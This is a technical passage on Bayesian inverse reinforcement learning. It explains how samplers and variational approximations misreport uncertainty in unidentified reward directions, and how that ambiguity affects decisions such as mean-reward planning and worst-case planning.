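Skalse and colleagues observe that a common response to an unidentified reward is to add assumptions until the data determine it uniquely. They prefer to describe the ambiguity and check whether every reward compatible with the data gives the same result in the intended application. This is also a good test for a normalization rule applied to finished samples. Fixing B at zero is acceptable if the reader only wants to know how much better A is than B. Removing shaping is acceptable if the reader wants the best policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place, but not if the actions may later lead to different states.

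A rule in the prior needs a justification from outside the demonstrations. The analyst may know that an option is worth nothing, or may have a price that expresses one feature in money. Bounds are reasonable when the rewards are ratings on a fixed scale. Unit length is a reasonable choice of units if beta is free to vary, but with a fixed beta it assumes a limit on how reliable the demonstrator can be.

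Lazzati and Metelli's prior suits someone who must choose one policy and is willing to stay close to the demonstrator's actions when nothing else is known. When the goal is to describe uncertainty about the reward itself, an informative prior with a stated justification is easier to defend than one whose width comes from an arbitrary bound on values. Readers can dispute a specific claim, such as "this commuter's coffee is worth at most half an hour of travel".

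## When do samplers and approximations misreport the uncertainty?

Even a well-justified prior helps only if the software computes its posterior correctly. Samplers and approximations often fail in the unidentified directions. Errors there do not change the predicted choices, so testing the model on held-out behavior will not reveal them.

Sampling and approximation errors can make intervals narrower than those of the exact posterior, or make something the demonstrations have determined look unknown.

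### How PolicyWalk moves through rewards

PolicyWalk, the sampler of Ramachandran and Amir, walks on a grid of reward vectors with spacing δ. It starts at a random grid point, computes an optimal policy for that reward, and then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a neighboring grid point at random, which normally means raising or lowering one state's reward by δ.
2. Compute the current policy's Q-values under the new reward. If another action now beats the policy's action in some state, update the policy, starting from the old one.
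3. Move to the new reward with a probability equal to its posterior density divided by the current one, or with certainty if that ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay.

Most of the reduction in computation comes from the second step. While the policy stays the same, its Q-values are linear in the rewards, so the sampler does not have to solve the planning problem again. When the policy changes, a few rounds of updating are usually enough.

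The small steps make the sampler slow to explore. In a random walk, steps in opposite directions mostly cancel, so the distance covered grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Suppose one reward has no effect on the likelihood and its prior has a standard deviation of 10. With δ at 0.1, the prior density hardly changes between neighboring grid points, so the sampler accepts nearly every move. After 1,000 moves of this reward, the walk is typically only 0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 3.2 from where it started.

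A histogram of the samples from that run is even narrower because it measures the spread around the run's own average. Its standard deviation is about 1.3, while the exact posterior's is 10. The sampler takes about 40,000 moves to produce one effective sample, which is as much information about this posterior as one independent draw gives. With 100 states, it takes about 4 million moves because each move changes only one of the 100 rewards.

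Larger steps would help here, but the identified directions limit their size. Small jumps give tightly correlated samples, and large ones lead to many rejections (Bajgar et al., 2024). For the demonstrator who picks A over B 80% of the time, the difference between the two rewards has a standard deviation of 0.24 after 100 choices, and the sum has one of 1.41. The sampler usually rejects a step much larger than 0.24 in either reward, because it makes the difference implausible. With steps of 0.24, the sampler needs about 35 accepted moves to spread the sum by 1.41. After 10,000 choices, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.025, and with steps of that size the same spread takes about 3,200 moves.

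With ten times as many demonstrations, this sampler therefore explores the unidentified direction about ten times more slowly. A run long enough for a small data set can understate the uncertainty for a large one.

Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues report what looks like a sampling failure in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*. They ran Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with a uniform prior on a gridworld and a road network. The distributions concentrated near the true reward and missed other regions that explained the demonstrations equally well. Under a uniform prior, those regions should have the same posterior density. The paper does not diagnose the cause, but a chain that had not yet reached the other regions would produce this result. The demonstrations could not have singled out the true reward, so the concentration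 around it is not a success, though it is easy to mistake for one.

### When known differences look unknown

Slow mixing can also make a posterior look too wide. Suppose an analyst runs four chains on the two-action example with very many demonstrations and starts them far apart. Each chain soon reaches the line of rewards where A is worth 1.386 more than B, but then hardly moves along it. If the chains stay near points where the two rewards sum to −12, −4, 4 and 12, the pooled samples for A's reward run from about −5 to 7, whereas the exact 95% interval is −0.69 to 2.08. The chains agree on the difference between the rewards, which is all the demonstrations can identify, but an analyst who looked only at A's reward might conclude that the demonstrations were uninformative.

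Perfect samples can mislead in the same way if the analyst summarizes each reward separately. With unlimited data, A's reward is 0.69 ± 0.71 and B's is −0.69 ± 0.71, and A is better in every sample. A reader who treated the two rewards as independent would give their difference a standard deviation of 1 and conclude that B has an 8% chance of being better.

The distortion is larger for state values because they share an uncertain overall level. In the earlier two-state environment, the values had standard deviations of 5.4σ and 6.0σ, but the standard deviation of their difference was only 1.2σ. Treating the values as independent would give 8.1σ for the difference.

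### What the fast-mixing theorem assumes

Ramachandran and Amir proved that PolicyWalk mixes quickly under a uniform prior. In an environment with N states, the number of steps it needs grows as N² times a factor that depends on the desired accuracy. Chan and van der Schaar object that the bound does not apply to infinite state spaces and soon becomes useless in large finite ones. The bound also requires the limit on rewards, Rmax, to shrink in proportion to 1/N, and this condition matters more for the reported uncertainty.

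The proof uses this condition to keep the posterior nearly flat. Every optimal Q-value lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ). The proof uses N for the number of observations as well as the number of states, so its log-likelihood varies by at most

$$\frac{2\beta N R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

across all allowed rewards. If Rmax is 1/N, then N cancels. With beta at 1 and gamma at 0.9, the limit is 20, so no reward can be more than e²⁰ times as likely as any other. The posterior density therefore stays within a constant factor of the prior, however large the environment and the data set become.

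That factor is about 500 million, but this is a worst case. The full Boltzmann formula gives a better idea of how much the observer learns. With these settings, the optimal Q-values of two actions in the same state differ by at most 18/N. A choice between two actions with a gap of g carries at most g²/8 nats of information about the reward (one nat is 1.44 bits), so N choices together carry at most 40.5/N nats. In an environment with 1,000 states, a thousand demonstrated choices would give the observer less than a tenth of a bit. So the chain mixes quickly in large environments, but the observer learns almost nothing about the reward from the demonstrations.

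The N² also leaves out a constant that depends on the range of the log-likelihood. For the settings above, that constant includes a factor of e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. Shrinking Rmax to 0.05/N would reduce this factor to about 7, but it would leave even less to learn.

Rescaling the rewards after sampling, as Ramachandran and Amir suggest, does not undo this. Multiplying the samples by k gives the posterior for a demonstrator whose beta is k times smaller. If the analyst shrinks rewards by a factor of 100, samples them with beta at 1 and then multiplies the samples by 100, the result is the posterior for a demonstrator with a beta of 0.01, who chooses almost at random.

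For example, suppose a demonstrator picks A over B in 80 of 100 one-step choices, beta is 1, and the rewards for A and B each have a uniform prior between −0.01 and 0.01. The posterior probability that A is better is only 60%, because the demonstrator would choose almost at random under any rewards the prior allows. Multiplying the posterior samples by 300 stretches the range to ±3 but leaves the probability at 60%. If the prior had covered ±3, the observer would be practically certain that A is better.

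Raising beta by the same factor while sampling would correct the inference. However, the range of the log-likelihood could then grow with N, and the proof would no longer guarantee fast mixing.

### A missing sum becomes evidence

In the same proof, Ramachandran and Amir also treat the denominator of the Boltzmann formula as a constant and drop it. This reduces the likelihood to exp(βE), where E is the sum of the optimal Q-values of the observed actions.

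In a task that never ends, with gamma at 0.9, adding 0.1 to every reward raises every optimal Q-value by 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. E sums these Q-values over the observations, so with 10 observations it rises by 10. If beta is 1, a likelihood without the denominator becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as large. The correct likelihood does not change, which is why demonstrations cannot identify this constant shift.

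The effect on the posterior depends on the prior. Under a uniform prior with bounds, the posterior falsely confines the overall level of the rewards to within about 0.01 of the highest level the bounds allow. With 10 states and independent standard normal priors, the average reward keeps its standard deviation of 0.32, but its mean moves from 0 to 10, an error that checking only the interval's width would miss.

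The mixing result still holds when the denominator is restored, because the log-likelihood still has a limited range. The paper does not say whether the software used in its experiments included the sum. Ramachandran and Amir compared posterior samples for two states in a 16-state environment with a set of generated rewards that had led to the same trajectory. The two scatter plots look similar, which is some evidence that the software worked.

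The normalizing sum is easy to compute when there are only a few actions. It becomes an intractable integral when a demonstration is a whole robot trajectory, because the observer has to consider every other trajectory the person could have shown. In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey prove that ignoring the integral is safe if it has the same value for every reward. For linear rewards with unit-length weights, that requires the feature totals of all possible trajectories to form a sphere around zero, which is hard to arrange in practice. In one of their examples, a robot learns from one demonstration whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically. If it ignores the integral and assumes the person is very reliable, it always concludes that the cup should be vertical.

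Double Metropolis-Hastings avoids computing the integral. When the sampler proposes a new reward, it also generates an artificial demonstration from the behavior model under that reward. The probability of accepting the proposal depends on how well the current and proposed rewards each explain the real and artificial demonstrations. Each reward's unknown integral appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the acceptance ratio, so it cancels.

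Hoegerman and Losey tested the method in three simulated robot tasks, with 100 simulated people per task and three demonstrations from each. Ignoring the integral gave the largest errors in the estimated weights, and Double Metropolis-Hastings gave the smallest. Double Metropolis-Hastings also gave the smallest errors in a study where 10 people physically corrected a robot arm, when the analysis allowed each correction to depend on earlier ones. These tests measured the error of the posterior mean, so they do not show whether the posterior had the right width.

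The published pseudocode also has a problem that could affect the posterior's width. When there are several demonstrations, exact cancellation requires a separate artificial one for each, but the pseudocode generates only one and counts it several times, which makes the sampler inexact.

### Mean-field shrinkage

Variational methods avoid slow random walks, but many use a mean-field approximation, which cannot represent correlations between rewards. In the two-action example, we can calculate the resulting error in the reported uncertainty exactly.

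Suppose r_A and r_B have independent normal priors with variance 1, and the demonstrations provide an amount of information h about their difference. This means that the log-likelihood falls by h/2 times the squared distance of the difference from its best-fitting value. The inverse of the posterior covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1+h & -h \\ -h & 1+h \end{pmatrix}.$$

Inverting it gives the exact variance of each reward. The mean-field approximation that minimizes the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence instead takes the reciprocal of each diagonal entry:

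$$\text{exact: } \frac{1+h}{1+2h}, \qquad \text{mean-field: } \frac{1}{1+h}.$$

As h grows, the exact variance approaches one half, but the mean-field variance approaches zero. This happens because the divergence heavily penalizes an approximation for putting probability where the posterior has almost none. The exact posterior is a long, narrow ridge, and an independent normal distribution stays on it only if its spread is about the width of the ridge.

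| Information h | Each reward, exact | Each reward, mean-field | Sum, exact | Sum, mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| 99 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| 999 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.41 | 0.04 |

*Standard deviations.*

If the demonstrator picks A 80% of the time, h reaches 99 after about 620 choices. At that point, the approximation understates the uncertainty about the sum by a factor of 10. It also slightly overstates the uncertainty about the difference, giving a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of 0.10.

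The error depends on the choice of parameters. In this example, the mean-field approximation would be exact if the analyst used the sum and difference of r_A and r_B instead of r_A and r_B themselves, because the sum and difference are independent under the posterior. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that the flat directions of the Hessian are the same at every reward, so an analyst can find these directions once and give them their own parameters.

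Another solution is to model the correlations, as Bajgar and colleagues (2026) do in their variational method, QVIRL. They do this partly because the likelihood does not change when all Q-values shift together. Their formula for the probability of a choice uses the variance of the difference between two Q-values. Suppose the Q-values of two actions differ by 1.386, and each has a standard deviation of 5 because their shared level is unknown. When beta is 1, the formula gives the better action a probability of 80% with the correlation included and 59% without it. If the demonstrator picks that action 80% of the time, an algorithm that ignored the correlation could improve its fit by shrinking both standard deviations.

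### A falling determinant in the Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied a mean-field posterior to language models. They fine-tuned models to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and then tried to infer that reward from pairs of completions of the same prompt, one from the fine-tuned model and one from the original. They modeled the reward as a weighted sum of text features taken from the language model, with the log-odds of preferring one text over another proportional to the difference in reward.

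They split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They tracked the remaining ambiguity with the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, a measure of the posterior's log volume. It fell in every round, and they describe a steady fall as concrete evidence that non-identifiability is decreasing.

The log-determinant can fall because of identified directions alone. In the two-action example, exact inference lowers it by 5.3 when h reaches 99, entirely because the difference becomes better known. It keeps falling as more data arrive, although the sum remains completely unidentified. The mean-field approximation lowers it by 9.2 at the same h because it also shrinks the variance of the sum.

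The log-determinant is hard to interpret. For Llama-3.2-1B, Bou and colleagues report a value of −196 after a single-round analysis and −897 after five successive rounds, with similar accuracy (76% and 75%). They conclude that successive updates make the reward more identifiable. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so the gap must come from a difference in the amount of data or from the approximation. If the weights started with variance 1 and one round provided little information about most of them, five times as much data would lower the log-determinant by nearly five times as much, which is close to the reported ratio of 4.6.

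They also report a lower value for the larger Llama-3.1-8B, −1,285, and take this as a sign that its reward is more identifiable. But that model's internal representation has 4,096 dimensions, and the smaller model's has 2,048. If the reward has a weight for every dimension, the value falls by an average of 0.31 per weight for the larger model and 0.44 for the smaller.

The practical results do not depend on this interpretation. The inferred reward ranked a non-toxic text above a toxic one 83% of the time with the smaller model and 92% with the larger. Fine-tuning the original model on the posterior mean from the second round or later reduced toxicity about as much as fine-tuning on the true reward. Fine-tuning on the first-round mean produced incoherent fragments that merely avoided toxic words, so additional data improved the estimate.

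The variance of the inferred reward also helped flag texts whose prompts contained irrelevant inserted keywords. It distinguished them from other texts with a score of about 0.87, where 0.5 is chance, while a toxicity classifier that used only the output scored below 0.6. Bou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data, which they cite as evidence that the variance reflects real ambiguity about the reward. But a linear reward would produce much of that correlation anyway, because they centered the features on the training average, which makes the reward's variance grow with distance from that average even under the prior alone.

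A more informative report would compare the posterior variance with the prior variance in each direction, using a posterior that includes correlations. Directions in which the two match may be non-identifiable, which the Hessian could confirm.

### A posterior tied to one Q-function

AVRIL, the method of Chan and van der Schaar, produces false certainty in a different way. It trains one neural network to output a mean and variance for the reward and another to output a single set of Q-values. The Bellman equation turns those Q-values into one implied reward, and a penalty weighted by a coefficient λ favors reward posteriors that assign high density to that reward. Chan and van der Schaar call it "theoretically suspect" to learn one Q-function for a distribution of rewards.

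We can calculate what the penalty does to the variance. Suppose the prior for a reward has variance τ², and the objective contains k penalty terms for every term that keeps the posterior close to the prior. If the implied reward equals the posterior mean, the variance that maximizes the objective is

$$\sigma^2 = \tau^2\,(1 - k\lambda).$$

When kλ reaches 1, the variance falls to zero. In the original AVRIL, each demonstrated step adds one term of each type, so k is 1 regardless of the number of demonstrations. The reported uncertainty therefore depends on the tuning coefficient λ instead of the amount of evidence.

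Bajgar and colleagues (2026) observed this sensitivity in a nine-tile gridworld, using a version of AVRIL that is given the map. With λ at 0.1, the posterior was essentially the prior. With λ at 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where MCMC gave values between 40 and 64. With λ at 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight states. The formula may explain this abrupt transition. The five actions in each state share one reward, so if the objective has five penalty terms for each prior term, the variance reaches zero at λ = 0.2.

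In the earlier gridworld with the avoided tile, Bajgar and colleagues (2024) found that AVRIL's posteriors were much narrower than those from MCMC and made the true rewards of both the goal and the unsafe tile extremely unlikely. They attributed the narrowness to AVRIL's use of a single Q-function.

### Faster sampling and tests of calibration

ValueWalk (Bajgar et al., 2024) samples Q-values with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior density to make long moves that the sampler is still likely to accept. Along a flat direction, the sampler keeps going the same way instead of stepping back and forth, so it covers a distance of 10 in about 100 steps of 0.1 instead of 10,000.

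Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk and with a version of PolicyWalk that also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo:

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

*Seconds per effective sample.*

At 144 states, PolicyWalk would take almost three days to draw a thousand effective samples, while ValueWalk would take 13 minutes. In an hour, PolicyWalk would draw about 15, too few to estimate a 95% interval.

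The convergence statistic R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain, and is close to 1 when the chains agree. On the nine-state gridworld, it was at most 1.01 for every reward with the two Hamiltonian samplers. PolicyWalk and ValueWalk also gave matching distributions for each of the nine rewards, although PolicyWalk needed a million samples because its samples were so strongly correlated. Since these two samplers move through different spaces, their agreement is good evidence that both worked. But the comparison covered each reward separately, so it could not detect errors in the correlations between rewards.

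ValueWalk must include a determinant to correct for the change from rewards to Q-values, but Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting it made no significant difference in practice. Omitting it cannot distort the spread along shaping directions, because the determinant depends only on which action is best in each state, and shaping does not change which action is best.

For QVIRL, Bajgar and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on the 100 random gridworlds mentioned earlier, with 25 demonstrated steps in each. They measured how often 90% credible intervals contained the true values, and how high the posterior density was at the true rewards. We calculated the last row of the table, which shows the results of ignoring the demonstrations and reporting the prior.

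| Method | True rewards inside the interval | True action probabilities inside the interval | Average log density at the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | −2.43 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | −2.44 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | −7.57 |
| Prior alone | 90% | About 90% | −2.52 |

AVRIL's intervals were far too narrow, even though Bajgar and colleagues chose λ to bring its posterior as close as possible to ValueWalk's on a separate set of gridworlds. Its log density was also much worse than the prior's, so the prior described the reward better than the posterior AVRIL computed from the demonstrations.

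The good results for the other two methods show that they compute the posterior accurately, but not that their intervals would be reliable for real demonstrators. The true rewards in the test came from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. The methods used the same distribution as their prior and were given the correct beta. Under these conditions, exact 90% intervals contain the true reward 90% of the time even when the demonstrations do not identify it, which is why the prior alone also scores 90%.

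The small difference between −2.43 and −2.52 shows that much of the posterior for each reward still came from the prior, which is unsurprising with 25 steps in a world of 64 states. If the real rewards had a wider spread than the prior, the intervals for these weakly informed rewards would be too narrow, and this test could not detect the problem.

### Treating equivalent rewards as one point

An algorithm can remove an unidentified direction from the search instead of moving along it. Balakrishnan and colleagues do this in BO-IRL, a method that looks for rewards with a high likelihood while solving as few planning problems as possible. After testing some rewards, it uses a Gaussian process to predict the likelihood of others and decides which to test next.

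Their first attempts failed because standard Gaussian processes assume that nearby reward parameters have similar likelihoods and treat distant ones as unrelated. Equivalent rewards can be far apart. They therefore map each reward to a new set of coordinates, one for each demonstrated trajectory τ:

$$\rho_\tau(R) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{\exp(R(\tau)) + \sum_{\tau'} \exp(R(\tau'))}.$$

Here R(τ) is the total discounted reward of the demonstrated trajectory, and the sum runs over random trajectories with the same starting state and length. Potential shaping changes the total reward of a trajectory with L steps by γᴸΦ(s_L) − Φ(s₀), because the intermediate terms cancel. Φ(s₀) cancels in the fraction because every trajectory has the same starting state, and γᴸ approaches zero as trajectories get longer, so equivalent rewards end up at the same point.

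BO-IRL found several separate regions of high likelihood where the sampler for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Bayesian IRL) had found one. It also needed to test fewer rewards to match the expert's performance. In a gridworld, BO-IRL tested 16 rewards on average and Bayesian IRL tested 630, although BO-IRL succeeded in 70% of runs and Bayesian IRL in 80%. On the road network, the averages were 2 and 98, and both methods succeeded in at least 80% of runs.

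The Gaussian process measures uncertainty about the likelihood of rewards the algorithm has not tested, which is different from the uncertainty in a reward posterior. It falls with more computing time, even without new demonstrations. To get probabilities for rewards, a user still has to combine the likelihood with a prior that also specifies how equivalent rewards share their probability.

*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses distances between rewards to estimate the likelihood. It assumes that the analyst has demonstrations from other tasks with known rewards, and it estimates a candidate reward's likelihood mainly from the tasks whose rewards are close to it. The paper proves that with enough data, the posterior concentrates on the set of rewards equivalent to the true one, but the theorem does not determine how the posterior spreads within that set. With limited data, two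 equivalent rewards can receive different estimated likelihoods because they are close to the rewards of different tasks, so the posterior may put more probability on one of them through estimation error.

### Checking unidentified directions separately

An analyst can detect most of these faults by running the usual diagnostics first on quantities that the demonstrations identify, such as action probabilities or gaps between Q-values. The same diagnostics can then be run on unidentified quantities, such as the average reward in a task that never ends or the free number v(s) for each state.

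Suppose four chains start at the same point and each make 1,000 small moves along a flat direction. Their averages differ more than the samples within each chain do, and R-hat for that direction is typically about 1.7. R-hat for the action probabilities could still be 1.00 in the same run, so both need to be checked. In that case, the samples are fine for predicting the demonstrator's choices in the original environment, but not for reporting intervals on the rewards. Starting the chains far apart makes the test stronger, since chains that all begin in one region may agree only because none has left it.

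Unidentified directions also allow a test that is not available elsewhere. Normally an analyst does not know what the correct posterior looks like, but here the conditional prior gives the answer in advance. In the two-action example with standard normal priors, the sum of the rewards must have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41, whatever the demonstrator does. With 80 choices of A and 20 of B, the faults in this section would give:

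| Method | Mean of the sum | Standard deviation of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0 | 1.41 |
| Random walk, 1,000 moves of 0.01 | Near the starting value | About 0.13 |
| Mean-field approximation | 0 | About 0.34 |
| Likelihood without its denominator | 100 | 1.41 |

If the prior links the identified and unidentified parts, the test has to account for what the demonstrations reveal about the identified part. With independent normal priors on all state-action rewards, the earlier formula gives the exact mean and covariance of v for any policy. For each posterior sample, the analyst can compute the policy, subtract the formula's mean for that policy from the sampled v, and rescale the difference using the covariance. Across the whole run, the results should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

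The same formula can remove the sampler's slow walk along the shaping directions. After each ordinary step, the algorithm keeps the policy and replaces v with a new draw from its conditional prior, which leaves the posterior unchanged. For priors without an exact formula, the sampler can propose large changes in v and accept or reject them using the prior alone. Neither move requires solving a new planning problem, because the effect of shaping on every Q-value is already known.

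## When does the unidentified part of the reward matter for decisions?

A wrong posterior in an unidentified direction does no harm if no decision depends on that direction. The test from Skalse and colleagues mentioned earlier makes this precise. Let f(R) be what unlimited data would reveal about a reward R, such as the demonstrator's policy, and let g(R) be the decision that someone wants to base on R. The ambiguity is harmless if

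$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2),$$

so that all rewards that fit the data lead to the same decision. If the condition fails, at least two of those rewards call for different decisions, and only the prior can favor one over the other.

### Which uses are safe?

The table applies the rule to rewards that depend on the state and action, assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator who visits every state. The last column matters only if beta is unknown, because a known beta identifies the reward's scale.

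| Use of the inferred reward | Can shaping change the decision? | Can scale change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy, same environment | No | No |
| Best policy within a fixed budget for an outside cost, same environment | No | No |
| Best policy after subtracting an outside cost from the reward, same environment | No | Yes |
| Best policy after the transitions or discount factor change | Yes | No |
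| Best average over posterior samples, same environment | No | Yes |
| Best average over the worst posterior samples, same environment | Yes | Yes |

Shaping is harmless in the same environment because it lowers every policy's return from a starting state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The ranking of policies stays the same, and so does the best policy within a budget. An optimal demonstrator leaves more than shaping unidentified. If the budget rules out the action that demonstrator takes, the observer has to choose among the others without knowing how they rank.

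To weigh a reward against a fee, an assistant needs both in the same unit. Suppose an optimal demonstrator picks A over B, and an assistant can then pay 2 to get A instead of B. With a normal prior of standard deviation τ on the difference between the two rewards, the posterior mean of the difference is 0.8τ, as calculated earlier. An assistant with τ = 1 expects a gain of 0.8 and doesn't pay, while one with τ = 10 expects a gain of 8 and does. The two assistants would still disagree after seeing the demonstrator make more choices between A and B.

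A changed environment can reverse the decision, as in the two-state example where the actions swapped destinations.

Uncertainty about the overall level of the rewards doesn't affect which option is better, but it can hide the risk that a risk-averse planner is supposed to avoid. Suppose A beats B by 1 in 90% of posterior samples and loses by 3 in the other 10%. A planner that maximizes the average return in the worst tenth of samples should pick B, because A averages 3 less than B there. Now let the overall level vary between samples with a standard deviation of 10, independently of which option is better. The worst tenth then consists mainly of samples with a low overall level. A averages −17.1 there and B averages −17.5, so the planner picks A. Measuring each return relative to the demonstrator's, or to the best achievable under the same reward, removes the shared level.

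### Planning with the posterior mean

Someone who wants a single policy has to combine many rewards. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it is enough to average them. For a fixed policy π with transition matrix T^π, the values of all states are a linear function of the rewards:

$$V^\pi(R) = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(R)\right] = V^\pi\left(\mathbb{E}[R]\right).$$

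The expected value of a policy under the posterior is therefore its value under the posterior mean reward. The loss from using policy π is V*(R) − V^π(R), where V*(R) is the best achievable value. Because V*(R) does not depend on π, the policy that is optimal for the mean reward also minimizes the expected loss from every starting state.

The published theorem is stated more generally, for any p-norm of the vector of losses across states, but the proof works only for the sum of the losses (p = 1). The claim fails for the largest loss (p = ∞) in an example with two states and two equally likely rewards, X and Y. In state 1, the action that is best on average loses 1 under X, and the alternative loses 1.1 under Y. In state 2, the roles of X and Y are reversed. The mean-reward policy always loses 1 in one of the states, so its largest loss is always 1. Switching to the alternative in state 2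 makes both losses occur under X, so the largest loss is 1.1 under X and zero under Y, or 0.55 on average.

The result holds widely for the ordinary expected loss. Lazzati and Metelli extend it to new environments and to policies that must stay within a cost budget. But the mean has to exist, which rules out priors with tails as heavy as the Cauchy's unless the data or a bound limits those tails. In a new environment, the mean also depends on the conditional prior for shaping. The theorem then gives the best decision under that prior but doesn't justify the prior.

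### A policy that contradicts the demonstrations

Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward can include actions the demonstrator did not take. Their example is a chain of five states with a discount factor of 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero between them, so the first action is best in every state, and the data contain it in every state.

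The observer knows the three middle rewards. Its priors for the two end rewards are normal distributions centered on the true values, with a standard deviation of 1, and limited to values between 0 and 1. The policy that is optimal for the posterior mean takes the wrong action at the left end. With a uniform prior, it takes the wrong action in the two leftmost states. The most probable reward (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate) gives the right policy under both priors.

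Much of this is due to the bounds, which move the prior means from 0.1 and 1 to 0.47 and 0.54, so the prior is no longer centered on the truth. If an agent that steps off either end stays in place, we calculate that the demonstrated policy is optimal only when the reward at the right end is at least 3.9 times the reward at the left end. Only 13% of the square of allowed rewards meets this condition, and a few noisy choices are not enough to move the mean into that region.

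The geometry shows when such a contradiction is possible. Ng and Russell's condition for a policy π to be optimal is a set of linear inequalities,

$$(T^\pi - T^a)(I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

If two rewards each make the demonstrated policy π optimal, so does their sum, and so does either one multiplied by a positive number. The rewards that make π optimal therefore form a convex cone, and the average of any rewards in the cone is also in it. This means π can be suboptimal under the posterior mean reward only if the posterior puts some probability outside the cone, however widely it spreads along shaping directions.

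Under the optimal model, a fully demonstrated policy leaves no probability on rewards that make that policy suboptimal. The Boltzmann model leaves some, because any observed action might have been a mistake. If the posterior is right, it is then reasonable to depart from the demonstrated action when the posterior mean reward favors another. An observer who knows that the demonstrator never errs should change the behavior model or raise beta, which fixes the problem while still allowing the observer to plan with the posterior mean.

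Choi and Kim also report that MAP estimates did better than posterior means in larger gridworlds. When both methods had the true Gaussian prior, the learned policies fell short of the best value by 0.50 to 2.21 with posterior means and by 0.16 to 0.77 with MAP estimates. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires an exact posterior mean and the right behavior model. The demonstrations came from an expert policy, while the likelihood assumed Boltzmann mistakes, and the posterior mean came from a slow sampler. Either problem could explain the gap, and so could chance, since there were only ten sets of training data.

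Two rewards that make the same policy optimal in the old environment can make different policies optimal in a new one, because the cone of rewards for which a policy is optimal depends on the environment. The unidentified part of the reward can therefore affect which policy is best in the new environment.

### Large rewards dominate the average

When the posterior covers several cones, the average depends on how large the rewards are in each. Suppose A is better by 1 in 70% of samples and B is better by 10 in the other 30%. A's mean advantage is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so the planner picks B even though A is better in most samples.

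This is the right decision if the two numbers are in the same unit and B really has more at stake. But if the demonstrator is optimal, the sizes 1 and 10 come from the prior. If the observer infers beta along with the reward, a sample with a beta of 0.1 has rewards ten times as large as a sample with a beta of 1 that explains the demonstrations equally well, so the samples that treat the demonstrator as least reliable get the most weight.

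The scale of a single reward doesn't affect which option is best, but in an average over many rewards, scale determines how much each sample counts. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) treats scale as a superficial ambiguity, like the choice between dollars and cents, and rescales every reward to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling each sample here in the same way would put A ahead by 0.4. It would also assume that the stakes are always equal, which the demonstrations cannot confirm either.

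### Best case, average and worst case

Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by how they handle the different rewards that fit the demonstrations. Best-case methods pick any one of these rewards and plan with it, average-case methods weight them by a prior, and worst-case methods minimize the largest loss that any of them could produce.

To compare them, suppose a robot must get past a surface that appears in no demonstration. It can go straight across (five steps on the surface), cut a corner (two steps) or go around. The table gives each route's return for three possible penalties per step on the surface.

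| Penalty per step | Straight across | Cut the corner | Go around |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | −20 | −4 | 5 |

A best-case method that happens to pick a penalty of zero goes straight across. If the prior gives the three penalties probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the average reward is 5.5 for going straight across, 6.2 for cutting the corner and 5 for going around, so an average-case planner cuts the corner. The largest losses compared with the best route are 25, 9 and 5, in the same order, so a worst-case planner goes around.

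Worst-case planning doesn't need probabilities, but it does need a limit on the penalty. If the largest possible penalty were 3 instead of 6, the worst-case planner would cut the corner, and if it were 1, it would go straight across. Without a limit, every route that touches the surface has an infinite worst-case loss. Lazzati and Metelli show that for general feasible sets, the worst-case loss can be infinite for every policy, in which case it can't be used to rank them. They also note that the loss is hard to calculate because this requires maximizing a convex function. The average-case planner also depends on the prior, but only through the mean penalty. It goes straight across if the mean is below 0.67, cuts the corner if it is between 0.67 and 1.5, and goes around if it is higher.

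*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes measuring how much performance a given application can lose because of the ambiguity, then choosing the option with the best worst case. The paper's algorithm, Rob-ReL, does this for comparisons between two policies, with guarantees on the data and computation it needs. The measurement is useful even to someone who rejects worst-case planning, since a loss near zero means that no prior could change the decision much.

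### What the policies earned

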